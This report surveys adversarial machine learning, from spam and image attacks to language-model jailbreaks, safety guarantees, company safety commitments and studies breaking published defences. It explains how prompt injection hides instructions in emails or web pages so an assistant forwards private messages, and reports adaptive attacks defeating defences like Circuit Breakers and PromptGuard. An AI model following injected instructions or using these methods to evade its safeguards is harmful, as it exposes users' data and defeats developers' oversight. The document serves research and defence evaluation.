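# From Adversarial Machine Learning Research to Verifiable Safety Guarantees for Deployed AI Systems

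## Adversarial machine learning and what counts as a safety guarantee

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in example data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the field to attacks that exploit this dependence on data and leaves break-ins to the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. Some attackers tamper with the training data, and others extract private records from a finished model. Much of the field's growth over the last decade came from the discovery that people can deliberately alter an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Researchers call such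 an input an adversarial example.

A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces these failures to training. A model works well on inputs that resemble its training data and fails on inputs that differ meaningfully from it. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot recognise a fish. People cannot always tell by looking which inputs will count as different for the model, and attackers search for those inputs.

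Companies that deploy AI systems also make claims about how safe they are, and attacks are one way to test those claims. How well an attack can test a claim depends largely on how the company words it.

### A spam message, a picture and a chatbot

Spam filters gave the field some of its first cases. A simple filter treats each word in a message as a small piece of evidence, so "cheap" counts towards spam and words common in ordinary mail count against it. A spammer can evade the filter by misspelling words that suggest spam ("che4p" is the example in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020)) or by adding "good" words that suggest ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek, two of the researchers who exposed this weakness in 2004 and 2005, thought it unrealistic that a spammer would see inside the filter. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), they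 expected the attacker to guess the good words or learn them by querying the filter. In an experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020), adding just one good word to each spam message raised the share of spam that got past a standard filter from 19% to 50%, though the second figure varied considerably between repetitions.

Attacks on images can be subtler. A greyscale image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a person will not notice if every pixel changes by two or three levels. In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and one by Biggio, independently found an efficient way to choose these changes. The attacker computes the model's gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker pushes the output towards the wrong answer, and then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that does. People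 still see the original object, but the model puts the picture in another class, often one that the attacker picked.

With chatbots, the attacker wants harmful help rather than a wrong label. Developers use safeguards, which are any measures that stop a deployed model from giving such help. These include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give harmful help anyway, for instance with a chemical weapon. One bad answer may be of little use to someone with a long and difficult project, so testers pay special attention to universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, compares such a method to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information.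 The threshold for "most" is a matter of convention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets it at success on more than 75% of the requests in a domain.

An attacker who alters an image starts from a real picture and may change it only slightly, so the permitted inputs form a well-defined neighbourhood. A jailbreak can be any text, and this difference affects every later attempt at a safety guarantee.

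The attacker also doesn't have to be the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. An email assistant might forward private messages to a stranger this way. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type themselves.) Developers look for all these weaknesses with red teams, which are people or programs that have permission to attack the system.

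### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker it has to stop. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model.

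For images, researchers usually express the limit as a distance. If x is a natural picture and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference and ε is the budget. With one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. Anyone trying to break a defence must also keep to the limit its designers stated. If the designers claim robustness to changes of size up to 1.5 on one measure of distance, and someone defeats the defence with changes that are small on another measure, Carlini and colleagues call that useful research but not a break, because the designers never claimed to withstand such changes.

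A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defence, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. Defenders may keep a small, replaceable secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but they should assume that attackers will learn the design. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

The right test, then, is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. One standard measure of robustness averages, over natural inputs, the worst result the attacker could cause within the budget. Evaluators can rarely compute that worst result exactly, so they substitute the best attack they have, and a poor attack makes any defence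 look good. Combining attacks also matters. If one attack fools a model on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half, each alone suggests 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each picture reduces accuracy to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

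Results usually come as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public attack competitions, gives per-attempt rates for 24 models in a challenge of November 2026, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 231 tries on the most resistant model and after six on the least. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, so these figures indicate only the rough scale. Still, even when the rate for one message sounds negligible, a patient attacker can sometimes break the model with fairly little effort.

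### Testing and verification

All of the evidence so far comes from testing, which *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) distinguishes from verification. Testing means running a system under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification means producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances.

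Testing and verification give opposite kinds of bound. Finding n inputs that cause failure shows that at least n such inputs exist. A security guarantee must show that *at most* n exist, and no list of failures can establish that. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A model may pass every test with one quick method of generating adversarial examples and then fail against a slower, more thorough one.

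Testing cannot cover every change an attacker could make to even a small image. Suppose an attacker can shift each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by up to three levels either way. If no pixel is close to black or white, each has seven possible values, so the image has 7 to the power of 784 variants, a number with 663 digits. A proof can cover them all by reasoning about the whole set at once, and researchers call such a proof about a model's output a certificate. Random trials are also unlikely to reveal rare faults that occur without an attacker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion uses, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

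Proofs can fail too, if their assumptions are wrong. Goodfellow and Papernot describe an early verification system that reached large image classifiers by assuming that only some of a network's internal units matter for a given input. The proof would not cover an adversarial example that worked through one of the ignored units. They also point out that the systems of the time checked only small neighbourhoods around particular images, while no one can list in advance all the images that a deployed model will receive. "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test," they wrote in 2017. Eight years later, Vassilev and colleagues still found that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice, without the kind of security proof that many cryptographic methods have.

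### The five parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim about a system's behaviour that states its scope, its assumptions and how it can be checked. For deployed AI systems that comes down to five parts:

1. The property: what the system will or will not do, in terms precise enough to settle a disputed case.
2. The inputs covered: one picture and its neighbourhood, a list of requests, or everything a user might type.
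3. The assumptions about the attacker, which is to say the threat model.
4. The confidence: proof, a probability, or the record of a failed search.
5. Who can check it: only the developer, a chosen auditor, or anybody with an account.

Developers have no shared format for any of this. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them across models.

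Consider the sentence "our model is robust to jailbreaks". It supplies none of the five parts in usable form. The FAR.AI tests of July 2026 make it possible to write a full version for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

> Testers found no attack method that got actionable help from GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 75% of the harmful requests in any of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). The claim covers 360 written requests, 1,500 attack variants, and the model as OpenAI served it in the week of 13 July 2026. The attacker has ordinary paid access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside programs send messages to the model, and uses only attacks prepared in advance. An attacker using the testers' random search would probably have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Anyone with an account, the requests and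 the attack variants can repeat the test.

The dollar figure is an estimate from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The long version is a much weaker claim than the slogan, but it has the advantage of being falsifiable.

Stating each part of the claim also shows its weaknesses. Someone or something must judge what counts as "actionable help", and Timm and colleagues used automated judges. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, these judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless outcomes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so a method near the 75% threshold could go uncounted. A chatbot that refused every request would also satisfy the claim. A developer who wants the claim to be meaningful to users should add a limit on false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

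The assumption about the attacker is the largest concession. The tests left out methods that adjust to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues acknowledge can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without such adaptive attacks as having very limited value. FAR.AI seems right to answer that the tests set a minimum standard, and that failing them shows a model is insecure but passing them does not show it is secure.

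The claim should include the date because new jailbreaks and new fixes make old results outdated. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers consistently find new jailbreaks and that companies can usually fix those they learn about.

### Three strengths of claim

The fourth part, confidence, comes in three strengths, and arguments about AI safety often slide from one to another.

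A claim can be true for all inputs in a set. For the picture above, the claim would be that the model gives x′ the same label as x for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε. No attacker who stays within the set can break such a claim, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set. Carlini and colleagues call the usual small-change threat model "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but they defend work on it because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Jailbreaks can be any text, so it is hard even to say what the set should be for them.

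A claim can instead be true with a stated probability for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. FAR.AI drew 1,000 attack variants at random from a space of more than 100 million and found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the scoring missed nothing, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the variants in that space are universal jailbreaks, which would still allow some 300,000 of them. Attackers also do not draw at random, and a probability that holds for one way of choosing attacks can be very wrong for another. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random variants (6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 variants (77%) that an experienced red-teamer put together from the same building blocks.

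The weakest claim is that testers did not break the system with a stated amount of effort, measured in money, as with the $14,000, or in time. Davies reports that testers jailbroke every system they examined, but that for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Seven hours will deter a casual attacker but perhaps not a determined one. The figure also depends on the testers and their methods, and a better method can suddenly lower it. Most claims that anyone can now make about jailbreaks have this form. Developers who want to base a decision on such a claim have to combine it with other evidence in a structured argument called a safety case.

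A sound guarantee about a model may not hold for the product built on it. The product may run a compressed, less robust copy of the model, or connect the model to tools, private data and software that the guarantee didn't cover. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker who hijacks an AI agent, a system that acts through such tools, may be able to run code or steal data, and that the damage depends on weaknesses in both the model and the surrounding infrastructure.

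## How attack research has grown and what developers have promised

Researchers now publish about eight papers a day on attacking and defending machine-learning models. As this research has grown, the companies that build the largest models have made promises about testing and protecting them, first to governments and later in their own policies. Whether these companies have committed to fixing the weaknesses that researchers expose depends on what the paper counts include and what the promises require.

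### Counting the papers

The best-known count of papers on adversarial examples began as an unfiltered list kept by Carlini, who linked to it in a guide for newcomers (Carlini, 2018). It had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. A research group at Waseda had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, bringing the total to 16,503. The list grew by an average of at most about 180 papers a month between late 2019 and September 2025, and by about 244 a month since.

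Some of that rise may come from a change of method. The Waseda group trained a classifier on Carlini's entries to recognise papers with similar wording, and the group lists every new paper that scores 40% or more. The classifier separates Carlini's entries from other papers almost perfectly, but the cut-off is low. The entries for August 2026 include attacks that poison training data, which differ from adversarial examples, and a study on detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

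*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), by another team, arrived at a similar order of magnitude. The team ran some 612,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv through a simple classifier and kept just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial examples. It wanted working defences for AI systems to attack, and after further filtering, much of it by hand, it had 40 code repositories whose results it could reproduce. It also selected for variety, so 40 is not a count of all the defences that work. Still, only a small part of this literature is in a form that an outsider can test.

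The counts for language models are smaller and more recent. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) estimates that more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences appeared from 2023 to 2025. Maloyan gives these figures in one sentence of a doctoral thesis, without explaining how they were reached. They are at least plausible compared with a better documented count in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), a team of three researchers and a colleague at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team took 932 papers from a database run by the firm Promptfoo and used a language model to extract the attacks from each. They found attacks in 863 papers, including 3 from the first half of 2023, 120 from the second half of 2024 and 259 from the first half of 2026. Of the 863, 604 were from the three years Maloyan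 covers. Promptfoo does not publish its criteria for including papers, so some of the growth could reflect more diligent collecting.

The papers in the Palo Alto Networks study mention attacks 6,366 times, but only about 18% of those mentions present an attack as new, so growth in papers does not mean equal growth in new attacks. One well-known method, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, appears in 376 papers under 29 names. The research also concentrates on getting harmful output from models, which is the aim of about three quarters of the attack types that Iyer and colleagues catalogued. None of the six public test sets they examined covers attacks that slow a system down or run up its costs.

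Attack papers outnumber defence papers in most of these tallies, but the ratio depends heavily on which reviews and venues are counted. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, hand-labelled the works cited in 16 review papers and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further group of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. One review of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of certified robustness or jailbreak filters cite more defence papers than attack papers. Security conferences publish about two attack papers for each defence paper, whereas AI conferences publish nearly equal numbers.

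Zhang argues that attack papers outnumber defence papers because an attack paper only has to show one failure, while a defence paper has to hold up against everything its readers can think of. Companies also have little reason to publish their own defences, so the public record probably understates what they use. The surplus of attack papers therefore doesn't prove that attackers are winning. A growing literature doesn't prove progress either. *Position* (2025) argues that a decade of considerable effort brought slow progress even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and that the problems of language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

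### What the companies promised

A developer can promise to run a test, to reach a result, to publish something, or to stop if things go wrong. A developer that promises only to run a test has kept its word even if the test goes badly. A promise to reach a result comes closest to a safety guarantee, if the developer specifies the result.

The White House obtained the first major set of promises in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording. The companies agreed to conduct internal and external "red-teaming of models or systems in areas including misuse", offer bounties for reports of weaknesses, and work towards sharing information on "attempts to circumvent safeguards". They also agreed to report on their adversarial testing.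 The text does not state how much red-teaming is enough or what should happen if the red team succeeds. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so it did not cover the models people were already using.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since. Each agreed to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Each also promised to set its own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

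The resulting protocols, known as frontier safety policies, are developers' published rules on which tests and safeguards their most capable models need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models. Nine describe conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protection. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

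Most of the policies name a threshold for how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, defines its Critical Capability Levels as the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The policies are much vaguer about how well the safeguards must resist attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm", and Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, called for safeguards "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". None of these phrases contains an attack success rate, a number of hours or a sum of money that would settle whether a safeguard is good enough.

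Even the capability thresholds are mostly described in words. METR singles out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, though xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and metrics. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave flexibility while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving". That is a fair point, and a fixed number could become obsolete within months or lead companies to tune their models to a particular test. But testers already use numbers, such as FAR.AI's 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks. A company could name a test, a date and a limit, and revise them in public.

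Two of the three leading developers changed their documents in 2026, and Anthropic made the larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced those versions on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it as the company "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on its own judgement that the benefits of a release exceed the risks.

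Both descriptions fit the layout of the latest version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The policy now puts more emphasis on publishing information and less on halting development, so outsiders have more to read but the company has committed to fewer firm limits. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development dates from before this change.

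In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with new legal requirements, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. METR's comparison covers Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

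Parts of these promises are now legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. As an awkward side effect, a company that writes a precise framework gives regulators more to hold it to than a company that writes a vague one.

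The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more. Signatories must define "measurable" tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and they may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Measure 5.1 also calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. As with OpenAI's policy, someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are robust enough.

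| Document | What the developer undertakes | Kind of promise | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Red-teaming, bounties, reports on testing | Run a test; publish | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A public protocol; no release above its risk thresholds | Publish; stop | Each company |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Safeguards for each capability level, or a pause | Reach a result; stop | Anthropic |
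| Anthropic's policy since then | Roadmap, risk reports, external review | Mainly publish | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk before deployment | Reach a result; stop | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, Version 3.0 | Mitigations at set capability levels, with halting conditions | Reach a result; stop | Google DeepMind |
| California's SB 53 | A public framework that the company must follow | Publish; comply with own rules | Each company |
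| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers; safeguards that withstand attack | Reach a result; stop | Each company, in measurable terms |

Developers largely set and graded their own tests until August 2026, when the EU became able to inspect models itself. In September, six companies signed another White House accord, this time with outside auditors.

### Whether companies kept their word

Only the White House commitments have been systematically checked. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the 16 signatories' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association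 for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worse on the promises closest to adversarial robustness. They averaged 35% on red-teaming. Seven of the 16 companies had documented internal red-teaming and eight had documented external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that their exercises covered all the risks listed in the commitment. Companies averaged 34% on bounties and other rewards for outside reports, and half scored zero. Watermarking raised the overall average. Companies averaged 92% on it, partly because those that make no audio or image models received full marks.

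These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is only indirect evidence of what they did. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without reporting it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and keeping security measures private can be sensible. Wang and colleagues also give two different averages for the protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), 17% and 23%, solely because Palantir has 0% in their text and 100% in their table.

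A company earns its point for red-teaming by documenting that it attacked its model, whether or not the attacks succeeded, so a high score would not be strong evidence of robustness either. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had acted because of the commitments or would have done the same things anyway.

The Seoul promise to publish a policy is easier to check. Twenty companies had made it by December 2025, and METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight signatories had published nothing that METR recognised as a policy. A promise to stop is much harder to assess, because it is tested only when a company has a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards, and the company can rewrite the promise before then. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient. A personal post by someone at Anthropic, *Responsible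 Scaling Policy v3*, replies in effect that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is an accurate reading of the old text, but it also means that the pledge to pause was weaker than it sounded.

### Does the research drive the promises?

The boom in papers on attacking language models can't have caused the red-teaming promises that the White House obtained in July 2023, because it came afterwards. The database that Iyer and colleagues used has only three such papers from the first half of that year, though it may miss some early ones. Older work on attacks may have played a part, since *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the field's first seminal paper to 2004. The promises can also influence research, because a company that pays bounties and hires outside red teams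 is paying people to discover attacks.

The language of the later documents shows clearer traces of influence. The EU Code mentions jailbreaking, a term that spread through the attack literature. OpenAI's framework requires a "threat model" for each category of risk, but the meaning of this borrowed term has changed. Attack researchers use it to describe an attacker, whereas METR uses it for a plausible pathway from an AI system to catastrophe. A company can describe such a pathway in detail without stating which attackers its safeguards should withstand.

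METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. These policies rely on tests of what models can do. OpenAI, for example, reported that its deep research system without safeguards was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Under most of the policies, a finding like that triggers stronger safeguards. A new jailbreak does not automatically do so, although it may change a company's view of whether its existing safeguards are sufficient.

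Of the possible causes, law has the best evidence behind it, at least for the newest documents. OpenAI's announcement of its governance framework names SB 53 and the EU Code as the requirements it addresses, and mentions no attack, incident or research paper. But GovAI points out that those laws grew partly out of earlier company policies, so law and voluntary promises have influenced each other. Companies probably also imitated one another. Discussing Anthropic's review of its own policy, Mowshowitz counts it as a success that the policy got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. Competition can also weaken promises, since Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its own if its rivals did not follow.

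A common cause could explain much of the parallel growth. The release of a more capable model gives researchers a new system to attack and also raises concern in governments. Zhang cites a surge of privacy attacks on language models after OpenAI released its GPT models, as one would expect if new products drive the research. Papers and promises would then increase together even if policymakers read none of the papers. There are thousands of papers but only a handful of policy documents, too few for a statistical comparison to distinguish a common cause from research influencing policy. A revised policy that cites a particular attack as the reason for tightening a requirement would be better evidence of that influence.

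The two trends also don't show whether deployed models have become harder to break. The number of attack papers would rise if models became weaker, but also if models became stronger while more people studied them. And a company can publish a longer policy without changing its safeguards.

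## Laboratory experiments: what happens when defences are attacked

Researchers test how well a published defence works by building an adaptive attack against it, within the limits its designers set on the attacker. They then compare the attack's success rate with the one the designers reported.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. One method added an eleventh answer, "adversarial", to a model that reads handwritten digits, and trained the model to give that answer for altered images. Carlini and Wagner first altered images as an attacker unaware of the defence would, and the model caught 98.5% of them. They then ran the same attack directly on the defended model, and it succeeded on every image with changes only about 10% larger on average.

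The second attack's success refutes any claim that the detector stops an attacker who knows about it. A failure would have been much less informative, because a different attack might still have worked. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Failed attacks are still evidence of robustness, especially when skilled people tried hard with full knowledge of the defence.

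### Three rounds of image defences

All ten detectors failed in 2017. Against an attacker who knew the defence, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even against an attacker who had never heard of them. The digit images had also made detection look easier than it is. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, the eleventh-answer method had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures in order to catch 70% of the adversarial ones. (Its designers had not claimed that it would work there.)

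A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which attackers follow to find harmful changes. Some added randomness, and others inserted a step that has no gradient. The harmful changes still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. The three researchers estimated the gradient by other means and broke six of the seven completely, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, while the seventh kept 55%.

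They also listed warning signs of a spoiled gradient. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the attack is broken and the defence may not be robust. The same is true if an attack cannot reach 100% success even with unlimited changes, since it could then replace the whole picture.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which means attacking the model throughout its training and teaching it the right answer for each altered picture. In the best-known version, the designer looks for the weights θ (the numbers that make up the model) that achieve

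min over θ of E [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change to it, and ℓ a penalty for wrong answers. E denotes the average over the training pictures. The inner "max" picks the change within the budget ε that most increases the penalty, and the outer "min" trains the model to make the resulting average penalty as small as possible. This model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could shift each colour value by about 8 levels out of 255, and the results were consistent with its designers' claims.

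According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. All thirteen defences in their study still failed, and most added no robustness. The attackers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and produced a model less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

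The way these studies chose their targets makes it unlikely that the attackers published only their successes. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, and Athalye and colleagues worked through the accepted papers of a single conference. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences for variety and reported on every one. They also wrote to all the designers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. Across the three studies, attackers at least partly broke 30 of 32 defences, and the two exceptions both used adversarial training. Carlini co-wrote all three studies, so the results come largely from one small group of skilled attackers, but they published their code for others to check.

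A successful attack shows only that a particular defence falls short of its claim. Tramèr and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the ideas behind the thirteen defences have no merit.

### How image robustness became measurable

Adversarial training gave the field a defence that held up well enough to be worth measuring over time. Researchers could agree on the attacker's budget, because it was a number, and on a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, which combines four methods and needs no manual tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking, runs AutoAttack on every submitted model and lists the result beside the model's ordinary accuracy.

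The current leader on CIFAR-10, published in 2024, classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71% under the strongest known attack with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. An attacker can therefore cause errors on about one more picture in five with changes that a person would not notice. The 2018 figure of 47% was for practically the same limit on changes, so this is real progress, though slow for a task with ten categories and tiny pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best score under attack is only 42.66%.

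Even this ranking depends on people who adapt attacks by hand. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, enough for first place on CIFAR-10. An attack adapted to its design then lowered the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks it second. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench records a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%. These drops are small compared with the collapses of 2017 to 2020, so the standard attacks seem to estimate the robustness of adversarially trained models fairly well, though the estimate is still only an upper bound.

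Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the ranking with ordinary models, which are trained without regard to attacks. The 98 robust models ranked under the main CIFAR-10 rules average 87.49% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. Some of that 12-point gap exists because robust models tend to use older designs. The gap is 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photographs, the top robust model gets 78.80% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model. It scores 62.12% under the standard attack, which has half the budget used on CIFAR-10. A company that adopts such a model has to accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs in exchange for resistance to attacks it may rarely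 face.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that adversarial training also scales poorly to large models, and that robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to others. It finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

### Twelve defences for language models

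Many researchers dropped the hard-won testing habits of image research when they moved on to chatbots. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that designers of language-model defences mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that they hadn't adapted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero.

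For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Some were automated searches that improved an attack step by step using the system's responses. Others came from a public competition with more than 500 participants.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the model's input | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
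| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs with a second model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

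On a standard fixed test, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those results gave no useful indication of what a determined attacker could do. Secrecy also did little to protect MELON. An attack that took no account of its hidden check succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge of the design raised the rate to 95%.

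On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In image research, by contrast, simple programs found adversarial images far more reliably than any person could. This difference is why a standard attack suite like AutoAttack could work for images, and why nobody has a convincing equivalent for text. A language-model defence that survives every automated attack may still fail against a human attacker.

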